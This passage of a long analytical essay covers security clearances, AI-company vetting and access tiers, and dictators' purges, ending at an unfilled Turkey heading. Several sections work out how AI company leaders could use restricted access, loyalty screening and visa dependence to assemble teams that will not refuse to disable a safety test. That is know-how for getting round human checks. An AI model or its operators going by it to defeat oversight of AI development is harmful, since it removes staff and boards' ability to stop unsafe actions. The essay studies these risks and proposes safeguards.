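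From 1956 Qian led China's missile programme. Ten years later China launched a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead. Dan Kimball, who had been under secretary of the Navy when Qian was arrested, called forcing Qian out the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

The government had some reason for caution. Qian was a Chinese citizen with a father in China, which the Communists had just taken over, and by the end of 1950 Chinese and American troops were fighting in Korea. But the government never produced public evidence that he had spied, and nobody accused him of obstructing his work. His case is more useful for showing how much harm one false positive can do than for showing how leaders remove dissenters. He might eventually have gone back to China without any pressure, but in 1949 he was trying to become a US citizen.

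### Revocations since 2025

Donald Trump began revoking security clearances on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, starting with the former intelligence officials who signed a 2020 letter suggesting that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. In the order, he accused them of using their standing to influence an election. The order also covered John Bolton, his former national security adviser, for publishing a memoir that allegedly risked revealing secrets.

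A March 2025 memorandum gave a vaguer reason, that access for the people it listed was "no longer in the national interest". Those named included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Most of them could not have obstructed an order, because they no longer worked for the executive branch or never had.

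Mark Zaid's inclusion on the same list matters more to serving employees because he is a lawyer for government whistleblowers, including the intelligence official whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. He needs a clearance to read the secrets his clients want to report. After the memorandum, agencies denied him access even to documents he had filed for current clients. An employee who sees something illegal in a secret programme is less likely to report it if experienced lawyers cannot hear the details.

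Other orders affected people because of where they worked. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the government's cybersecurity agency and had rejected claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. In the order, Trump accused Krebs of abusing his office to suppress opposing views. The order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company that employed Krebs, pending a review. The company said that fewer than ten of its staff held clearances. Krebs resigned a week later, saying that he wanted to fight the order without involving his employer. The suspension had given SentinelOne a reason to want him to leave, even though the government had not asked it to dismiss anyone.

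Trump used the same method against law firms. His orders threatened their contracts, their access to government buildings and their employees' clearances. His stated reasons were risks to national security and discriminatory hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* (2026). He lifted the order against Paul Weiss within a week, after the firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that it and the administration both supported.

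In August 2025 the administration revoked the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, accused them of politicising or mishandling intelligence. *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (Riccardi and Toropin, 2026) reports that some had worked on matters that had long angered Trump, such as the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help him. This group most resembles staff who might resist, because some of its members still held jobs they could not do without a clearance.

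A year later the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, Biden's Air Force secretary. It accused him of disclosing sensitive information about the jet from Qatar that Trump uses as Air Force One. Kendall denied disclosing anything classified and said he would sue, Riccardi and Toropin report. A leak about the president's aircraft would be a legitimate reason to revoke a clearance. Investigators can also test that allegation, unlike the claim that someone's access no longer serves the national interest.

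### What the courts have decided

Four law firms sued over presidential orders against them and won. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Howell (2025) wrote that no president had ever issued such an order against a prominent law firm. Three other judges in Washington blocked the orders against Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. By June 2025, every court to rule on one of these orders had found grave constitutional violations, according to *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

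Zaid won a preliminary injunction in December 2025 despite *Egan*. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia distinguished the judgment that someone is a security risk, which courts may not review, from the methods officials use to reach it, which they may. An appeals court had allowed federal employees to challenge questions on a security form in 1993, and in 2012 it let an FBI employee argue that colleagues had prompted an inquiry into him by knowingly giving false information. Nobody had assessed Zaid before the agencies cancelled his clearance on the president's instructions, so the judge could rule on the missing process without second-guessing any expert.

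Ali found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for representing clients who opposed it, and had probably denied him due process. The injunction did not restore anyone else's clearance. *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government said it would comply, but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons.

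The government also appealed, and an appeals court heard its arguments against the law firms in May 2026. Paul Clement, who represented the firms, told the judges that one Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual review, but that the government suspended it weeks later along with everyone else's at the firm. He added that some of the people affected were about to serve as military reserve officers (The Texas Lawbook). The government's lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason is race or religion (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026), the government gained little ground at the hearing. If it wins anyway, a president will be able to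 revoke clearances openly as punishment.

### Whether the rules restrain leaders

Some form of clearance is hard to avoid. Vetting failed to stop Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass from passing information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. Fuchs had belonged to the German Communist Party, and British officials let him work on the bomb despite a report of this, so asking about political associations made some sense. But the same question would have flagged Oppenheimer, whose Communist ties were at least as well known. Soviet files opened since the Cold War have produced no good evidence that he was a spy.

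Published rules also give people who lose their clearances grounds to challenge the decision. In 1957 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered John Service's reinstatement because the State Department had broken its own regulations. Granholm relied on the AEC's rules when she voided the Oppenheimer decision, and Ali compared Zaid's treatment with the process agencies give everyone else. If a private laboratory has no written criteria for access, a researcher who loses it may be unable to show that the laboratory broke a rule.

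But Service waited more than five years for a decision in his favor, Zaid waited nine months, and Oppenheimer died before his came. A leader who only needs someone out of the way for a few months, while staff carry out an order, can succeed even if a court later rules against the removal. People who win may also not regain their influence. Service returned to the State Department, for example, but it posted him to Liverpool.

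Leaders are easiest to stop when they act openly against a list of named critics. If the agencies had opened a file on Zaid, asked a trained adjudicator to find some doubt under one of the 13 guidelines and offered him an internal appeal, *Egan* might have kept the case out of court even if their motive was the same. El-Ganayni's suit failed for much the same reason. Staff who are fired may have more room to challenge the decision than those who lose a clearance. In July 2026 an appeals court upheld an order that intelligence officers fired over diversity assignments must be allowed to appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government asked the full court to reconsider.

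Congress has partly addressed this problem by forbidding agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing. An employee who thinks this has happened can complain to an inspector general, but the head of the agency usually decides what to do about the findings.

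## Vetting and restricted access at AI companies

Most people who build AI models work with commercial secrets rather than classified ones, so they don't need a government clearance. Their employers decide whom to investigate and what each person can access, partly through graded levels of permission called access tiers. These tiers can protect a model's weights from spies, but they can also keep employees who might object to a plan from finding out about it.

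### Spies, thieves and false applicants

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, with planting it. According to the complaint, as summarised by Kanchwala (2026) in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, he was not authorised to attend meetings in that room. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television, and security staff found a similar recorder in his bag.

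Alfozan is presumed innocent, and it is unclear whether a foreign government was involved. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which his wife and son left the country (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). A Saudi royal had also tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. But on 24 November a judge released him on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he had spied for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). His lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

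If the complaint is right, a stricter rule about who could open that door might have prevented the bugging without anyone having to judge the engineer's character.

A federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft for stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology to benefit China (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In another case, a grand jury charged three Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors say confidential data ended up in places including Iran (Justice Department, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*).

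Some people may try to get hired in order to steal. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more to try. It also warned that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure staff after they joined (filing quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Checking applicants' identities has very little to do with loyalty screening, because it doesn't reveal their opinions.

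At OpenAI, some of the strongest demands for security came from employees who criticised the leadership. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had warned executives and the board about lax controls since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. A company that screens out its critics might lose the employees who warn it about weak security.

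### What the companies do now

The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Meta's superintelligence laboratory has its own building, which other employees cannot enter. Constantin writes that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

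Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. The company told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Outsiders cannot tell from this description whether a team looks only for copied files and suspicious contacts or also for staff who criticise the leadership. Former intelligence officers are well suited to the first task and would probably be good at the second.

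OpenAI has also limited what employees can read. It kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI told Reuters that its most sensitive code is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. In August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

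### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed public proposal for vetting AI staff is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable intelligence services. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to prepare and a budget of up to $1 billion. They consulted security staff from AI companies, including OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though participants did not necessarily endorse the result. The standard is a preliminary draft, meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to.

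Every job at the company would have one of five sensitivity levels, depending on how much access it gives to the most capable models and the systems that protect them.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | What the employee must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Same questionnaire, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
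| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel, working under dual authorisation |
| 5 | Same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians of the weights, restrictions after leaving |

The questionnaire is a private version of the form that applicants for US government clearances fill in, limited to information that companies can lawfully obtain. Companies would rescreen people at level 1 every 18 months and people at level 5 every 13 months. Only people at level 5 could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

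Dual authorisation requires two approved people to agree before anyone carries out a critical operation, such as moving a model's weights. For operations on weights, at least one must be a level 5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider dual authorisation especially important because private vetting is unlikely to catch every skilled spy. They doubt that companies can vet well enough on their own, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws.

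These levels do not require anyone to ask about an employee's opinions. The overlap with loyalty screening comes from the insider threat programme, which brings together security, legal and human resources staff and can suspend someone's access when signs of risk appear. The draft builds on US government guidance that some insider crimes often follow "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with coworkers. The guidance also warns about privacy and recommends involving lawyers.

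An engineer who keeps complaining about skipped safety tests could easily look disgruntled. Since thieves are much rarer than unhappy employees, nearly everyone flagged as disgruntled would be innocent, as with polygraph screening. Unhappiness might justify checking whether someone has copied unusual files, but would be a poor reason to remove their access.

The draft leaves the criteria for judging individuals to a separate framework document, so a company that adopts the five levels still has to decide what counts against someone and who makes that judgment. Those choices matter more to dissenters than the number of levels.

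A company can reasonably bar a former custodian from revealing how it protects its weights. But if the restrictions cover anything learned at level 5, they could also silence someone who resigned because the company had concealed a safety failure.

### An offer of help with vetting

In early June 2026, President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the possible forms of partnership, along with sharing threat intelligence and testing the companies' defences. Officials had 120 days to develop the partnerships.

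The help could be valuable because a company can verify an applicant's degree and call former employers, but it usually cannot find out whether a foreign intelligence service has been in touch with the applicant. The scheme is also voluntary. However, the memorandum has no rules on what officials may tell a company about an employee, or on how the employee could correct a mistake.

In the same memorandum, Trump ordered officials to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or prevent its use. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A military has good reasons for wanting this, since a supplier that switched off a system during a battle could get soldiers killed. But the policy also gives the officials offering to vet staff an interest in whether those staff would resist military uses of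 AI. Signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" would be obvious examples. There is no public evidence that officials have used their help with vetting to identify such people.

### When Anthropic's foreign staff lost access

On 12 June 2026, about a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in San Francisco counts as exporting it to that colleague's country. The rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so within the country they apply mainly to people on temporary visas.

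Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off access for its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Officials had earlier floated a broader ban on foreign employees using the most advanced models at US companies, but dropped it from a June executive order after the industry objected.

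The letter arrived during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of its Claude models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the control, while the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day showed why it had been right to drop the company. His comment does not prove that the Commerce Department meant to punish Anthropic. Whatever the department's motive, the control affected foreign employees regardless of their views on the Pentagon.

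Still, the episode shows how quickly a whole category of staff can lose access without anyone having to accuse them of wrongdoing. For 18 days, these people kept their jobs but could not use two of the company's most important models.

### Clearances for research on codes

On 6 December 2026, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The agency was also considering whether to require companies to show it any significant code-breaking results first. Reuters cited two anonymous sources, and the NSA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would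 enforce them.

The security concern is serious. Days earlier, the NSA and technology companies had announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than people had believed. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI companies had told the agency they could plausibly break encryption. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees this work and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected that foreign companies would continue the research because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

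A clearance requirement would also give the government a say in who works on a project. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so companies would have to get exemptions for their foreign experts or leave them out. One source told Reuters that some cryptographers could lose access to their own work. The government could also exclude an American researcher, and courts rarely review its reasons. If that researcher had objected to how the NSA planned to use a discovery, the company might be unable to keep them on the project even if it wanted to.

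Such a rule would cover one narrow field, and few employees outside it would notice. Its effect on staff resistance would depend on whether the government extended it to other work, such as training the most capable models.

### Staff who depend on a visa

According to Just Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who need a visa to keep working must be smaller. The companies do not publish their own numbers.

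An employee on an H-1B visa, a common US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If the company was also sponsoring their application for permanent residence, they may have to restart part of it. An employee with children in a local school may therefore know that refusing an order could force the family to move abroad, even if no manager makes a threat.

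Suppose that six of the ten people in the 100-person company who would have refused without waiting for others were on visas, and became unwilling to refuse until 30 others had. Only four people would then refuse. The result would be the same if the company had dismissed the six, but this way it would keep their labour.

This is an inference from how visas work, and it may not apply to everyone. A well-known researcher could probably find another sponsor within days. Evidence that AI companies deliberately use visas as leverage is also lacking. Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had favoured temporary visa holders over American workers. A company might favour visa holders because it wanted dependent staff or simply because it wanted to keep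 particular engineers, so the settlement is not evidence that OpenAI put pressure on the people it hired.

Export rules can add to this dependence, since a Chinese researcher might rely on the same employer for both a visa and an export licence application. Chinese nationals may need a licence for some controlled work, and the employer has to apply separately for each person and keep them away from the work until the licence is granted. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse such licences.

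Just Security argues against blanket exclusion, partly because it would push good researchers toward China, as happened with Qian Xuesen. Companies could instead judge people by their conduct and contacts, and scale the checks to the damage each person could do. Most employees would need little more than a check of their immigration status and government watch lists, while the few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a much deeper investigation. A rule for military technology already works partly this way. Its criteria include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents and business ties, and nationality alone is not a reason to refuse access.

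### How access tiers could produce obedience

There is no well-documented case of an AI company moving someone to a lower tier for objecting to its plans, so the danger described here is an inference from how tiers work. The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026, covered in a later section, are a different kind of case because those people lost their jobs.

Tiers reduce the number of people who have to agree. In the example from the section on detection, 200 of a company's 1,000 employees would refuse to disable a safety test. If the leaders give the job to ten people chosen at random, there is an 11% chance that none would refuse. With three people, the chance is 51%.

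Now suppose the leaders choose only from the 712 employees who passed the imperfect loyalty test in that example, 40 of whom would still refuse. The chance of a team with no refusers rises to 56% for ten people and 84% for three. A purge based on the same test would have removed the other 288 employees. Under restricted access, those employees keep their jobs and continue doing other useful work, so the leaders lose much less from the test's mistakes.

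People outside the tier may also never learn there is something to refuse. When most of OpenAI's code was in one place, an engineer could in principle have noticed that someone had removed a safety check from an unrelated project. Closing off sensitive code makes theft harder, but it also ends this kind of accidental oversight. And if someone inside a closed building does refuse, colleagues elsewhere may not hear about it and so won't be encouraged to join in.

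An employee who loses access but keeps the job has no dismissal letter or public departure to point to, and the company can often truthfully say they no longer needed access.

Secrecy has limits as a way of controlling staff. The rest of the company will learn of a release that reaches millions of users, even if only three people prepared it. The few people with access also become hard to replace, so a refusal by one of them is more disruptive than it would be in a large team. Access tiers would be most useful to leaders for quick actions that need only a few people and that outsiders cannot see, such as changing how a model behaves for a single customer or copying it to another organisation.

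A board could check for misuse by asking for a record of every change in access, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. If critics lose access more often than colleagues in the same jobs, the company should have to explain why. The record would not include people whom leaders never invited onto a project.

### Whether a second signature gives staff a veto

Defenders of strict security can reply that dual authorisation makes leaders more dependent on their staff. A chief executive who could once have copied a model alone, or with one compliant engineer, would now need two approved people. Either of them could refuse or report what happened, which makes it harder for a leader to act in secret.

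How much power a multi-person approval rule gives staff depends on how many people can provide the approvals. If any k of n authorised people can approve an action, blocking it takes at least n − k + 1 refusals. With three authorised people and two signatures required, two refusals are enough. With ten authorised people, nine have to refuse, because any two who are willing can approve the action. Requiring two signatures instead of one in a group of ten only reduces the number of refusals needed from ten to nine.

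A smaller group gives each member more power, but it also means leaders have fewer people to select. If the chief executive chooses the three custodians and can replace them at will, a refusal may only delay the order until someone else takes over. The government guidance in the SL5 draft suggests that companies consider rotating the people who give approvals, so that the same two cannot easily conspire to steal. Rotation is a sensible protection against theft, but it also gives leaders a routine reason to move a reluctant custodian.

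Dual authorisation would restrain leaders much more if one of the two signatories were someone the chief executive could not appoint, reassign or dismiss. A board committee could choose that person. The board would still have to be willing to support a refusal, and the second signature would slow the company down in an emergency.

### Letting outsiders judge staff

Vetting would be less dangerous if the people giving orders did not also decide which staff to trust. Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive intelligence about employees to itself and send companies only a recommendation about each person's access.

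This proposal responds to a conflict with California law, which applies to most leading AI companies because they are headquartered there. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Showing a spy the report could reveal how investigators found them. Congress could also override these requirements for a small number of sensitive jobs.

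But the same requirements protect applicants who are not spies. An applicant who sees the report can correct errors, for example by pointing out that the suspicious business partner in Shanghai is someone else with the same name. If the recommendation is secret, the applicant may learn only that another candidate got the job, and even the company may not know the reason for the recommendation.

Government officials would be better placed than a chief executive to judge an employee who had criticised the company's safety record, because they would have less interest in protecting the company from embarrassment, but they would be worse placed to judge someone who objected to military work, because the government itself is likely to want the work done. OHCHR's argument for independent vetting in public institutions applies here too, as reviewers should not have a stake in the result.

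A panel independent of both the company and the government could examine the secret evidence and question the employee without revealing sources. The company would still decide what work people did, but would need the panel's agreement before denying someone access on security grounds. If it had to act urgently to stop a theft, it could suspend access first and send the case to the panel within a few days. Intelligence agencies might refuse to share their evidence with the panel. The company would then have to choose between ignoring a warning and acting on one it could not check.

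## Whom authoritarian rulers purge, and when

There is little public evidence on how AI companies remove people their leaders distrust, but political scientists have studied hundreds of purges by dictators. Removing such people is more dangerous for a dictator than for a company's leaders, because the people he wants to remove may command troops.

### Keeping the army from seizing power

James Quinlivan of the research organisation RAND described in *Coup-Proofing* (1999) how the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia protected themselves from their own armies. They gave the posts that matter most in a coup, such as command of the troops around the capital, to relatives and members of their own ethnic or religious group. Saddam Hussein, for example, relied on men from around his home town of Tikrit.

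The rulers also built a second armed force with its own chain of command, such as the Saudi National Guard. It needed only to hold off disloyal units near the palace and the ministries, not to defeat the whole army. Several security agencies with overlapping duties watched the army and one another. An officer who wanted to plot could not know which colleagues reported to which agency, so he had good reason to keep quiet.

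Purges make room for these arrangements, since a ruler cannot put his cousin in command of the capital's garrison until he removes the current commander. But any of these changes can alarm the army. In a 2018 study, the political scientist Erica De Bruin found that parallel forces help rulers defeat coup attempts, but that creating a new one makes an attempt more likely during the following year.

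### Why a threatened ruler may hesitate

In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Officers refused to obey his replacement. Within 17 hours they had taken over the main government buildings and arrested Sharif.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, used cases like this to question the common view that rulers purge when the danger of a coup is greatest. A ruler in that position has the most to gain from a purge, but the officers he wants to remove are also well placed to overthrow him first. Many rulers purge openly, rather than avoiding this problem by purging in secret, as other scholars had suggested. Saddam Hussein typically had the names of suspected officers announced, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle in front of a party meeting.

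Sudduth argued that rulers purge when their rivals are temporarily weak. In her mathematical model, a coup would succeed with probability p₁ if the elite acted now, and with probability p₂ if they waited and the ruler removed nobody. A purge of size c takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep their followers at first, but it eventually lowers the later probability to p₂/(1 + c). The elite will put up with a purge as long as waiting still gives them at least as good a chance as acting now. The largest purge they will tolerate is therefore:

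c = p₂/p₁ − 1

Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance of success this year and a 50% chance next year, but the ruler can carry out a purge that cuts next year's chance to 20%. The officers gain nothing by acting at once, so they wait, and the purge then prevents their chances from improving. If a coup instead had a 50% chance this year and a 20% chance next year, the officers would do better to act immediately, and even a small purge would give them more reason to do so. A ruler will also hold back if a purge would do him more harm than the added security is worth.

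Everyone in the model knows the probabilities, but real rulers have to guess them. Sharif presumably thought he would get away with it.

### The first years after a coup

Sudduth argues that rivals are especially weak just after a coup brings a new ruler to power. Everyone has seen that enough armed men supported him to overthrow his predecessor, so an officer who dislikes him expects to find few allies. In the terms used earlier, officers with high thresholds see no sign that anyone will act first. As the months pass, the coup becomes weaker evidence of the ruler's current support, and plotting grows more attractive again.

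To test this, Sudduth used news reports and histories to record purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She counted a year as a purge year if the ruler dismissed, replaced or demoted people with access to armed force because they were popular enough to threaten him, criticised his policies or had allegedly plotted against him. She did not count dismissals for incompetence or punishments of officers who had fought against the ruler during the coup that brought him to power. Purges took place in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule she studied.

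One year into a leader's rule, the odds of a purge were about three times as high for leaders who had taken power in a coup as for other leaders, and the odds of losing power in a coup were about a third as high. The higher odds of a purge lasted about six years, and the lower odds of a coup lasted about three.

An older study by John Londregan and Keith Poole found that a successful coup makes another one more likely for up to six years. This finding makes it less certain that new rulers are safe, even if they do purge more.

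Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, a doctoral thesis that Sudduth wrote under an earlier name, estimated the effect of coup risk on purges more generally. A ruler with a 4% chance of losing power in a coup that year had about a 5% chance of carrying out a purge. At a 10% coup risk, the chance of a purge fell to 4%. The direction supports her theory, but a difference of one percentage point would help little in predicting what any particular ruler will do.

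Failed coups made a larger difference. Just after surviving one, a ruler was seven percentage points more likely to purge the military in a given year than a similar ruler who had never faced one, and the gap was still about five points after six years. Part of the gap arose because rulers punished the plotters. This accounted for 80% of purges in the first year after a failed coup, 36% in the second, and none of those in the data for later years.

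A failed coup may also give a ruler the chance to build parallel forces. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how rulers then divide their armed forces without provoking the army, and builds on the idea that such efforts succeed only if the timing is right. Koga's results offer some indirect support for this idea. When the estimated risk of a coup attempt rose from zero to 10%, the share of ground forces in paramilitary units fell slightly the following year, from 37% to 35.7%. This share is a rough measure of parallel forces, because governments also create paramilitary units to fight rebels.

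### What happens to fellow plotters

Two of the officers who led Iraq's July 1968 coup with Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became his defence and interior ministers. Within a few years, al-Bakr had pushed both out. By helping him to power, they had also shown that they were willing and able to overthrow a president.

Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, looked for this pattern among 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and politburos, that took power through coups between 1948 and 2000. They expected new dictators to weigh a colleague's usefulness against the threat he posed. Removing a colleague who commanded troops or secret police would leave the dictator weaker against protesters and foreign enemies, but a colleague who played a leading part in the last coup might also lead the next one.

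| Member of the ruling body | Number | Purged | Share purged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military or security, led the coup | 82 | 14 | 17% |
| Military or security, did not lead it | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Civilian, led the coup | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Civilian, did not lead it | 84 | 12 | 14% |

Military men who had led the coup were about five times as likely to be purged as those who had not. The difference remained when Goldring and Matthews accounted for the ruler, the year and how long each person had served. They had expected civilian plotters to be the most vulnerable group, but there were only nine, five of them from Czechoslovakia, where civilians in the Communist Party organised the takeover. They chose the 32 bodies partly for the quality of their records, so the percentages may not hold for coups in general.

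Al-Bakr purged the obvious rivals, but in 1979 Saddam Hussein, who had helped persuade him to remove the defence minister, forced him to resign. Saddam had played only a small part in the 1968 coup, so Goldring and Matthews do not count him among its leaders.

### Dismissing ministers or moving them

Most rulers change their teams a few people at a time. Eight heads of the Belarusian security police left the post between 1994 and 2020. Only one retired, and President Alexander Lukashenko moved the others to jobs such as defence minister, ambassador or head of a state company.

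*Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) compares dismissals with reshuffles using yearly lists of cabinet members under 402 authoritarian leaders between 1967 and 2020. On average, about 22% of a cabinet left for good each year, and 18% changed posts or returned after an absence. Leaders with the lowest dismissal rates had about a 6.5% chance of losing office in the following year, compared with 23.5% for those with the highest. For reshuffles, the chance fell from 12% at the lowest rates to 4% at the highest.

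Baturo and Olar suggest that a minister who sees colleagues dismissed every few months expects to be next, and so has less to lose by joining a plot. In the summer of 1991, for instance, the head of the KGB and the Soviet prime minister learned that Mikhail Gorbachev was about to replace them, and that August they took part in a coup attempt. A minister who expects another good job has more reason to wait. Moving ministers to new posts also separates them from the subordinates who owe them favours, making it harder for them to organise anything.

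Higher dismissal rates went together with more coup attempts and weaker economic performance, as this explanation predicts. But rulers already in trouble may dismiss more people. Baturo and Olar found much the same pattern after controlling for protests, failed coups, economic growth and the type of government. They acknowledge that such data cannot prove cause and effect, and their count of dismissals includes some ministers who retired or died.

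These results are compatible with Sudduth's, because she asked when rulers purge the military, while Baturo and Olar asked what happens to rulers who dismiss ministers. Baturo and Olar also found that dismissals did not harm rulers who had just survived a coup attempt, which is when Sudduth would expect a purge to be safest.

### Threatening thousands of officials at once

A ruler cannot know thousands of junior officials personally, so he must judge them by their results. *Mass Purges* (Pablo Montagnes and Stephane Wolton, 2019) models a ruler who uses the threat of removal both to make officials work harder and to find out which of them share his aims. Officials who share his aims work harder anyway, so good results are a sign of loyalty. But once the punishment is severe enough, the others work hard too, out of fear.

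Suppose a ruler has 100 officials, half of whom share the ruler's aims. If failure means losing the job, perhaps 40 of the 50 loyal officials and 20 of the 50 others meet their targets. If it means prison, 45 of the loyal officials and 40 of the others might. The table shows what happens if the ruler removes everyone who misses the target.

| Punishment | Officials who meet the target | Removed | Loyal share of those who remain |
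|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the job | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| Prison | 85 | 15 | 53% |

The harsher threat makes officials work harder, but it leaves the ruler with officials who obey only out of fear. If he believes that replacements would be more loyal on average, he has a reason to remove some successful officials too, even though he cannot tell which of them are faking. Montagnes and Wolton conclude that mild purges have clear targets, whereas no level of performance guarantees an official's safety in a violent purge. They also find that more violence always improves performance, but improves the choice of officials only up to a point.

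In the model, the ruler observes how well people do their normal work, which may reveal little about who would refuse an unusual order, as with the engineers whose performance reviews were all good. The model also assumes that loyalty is hidden but that the ruler can assess people individually, whereas Stalin's police often had only denunciations as evidence.

### Turkey after July 2016

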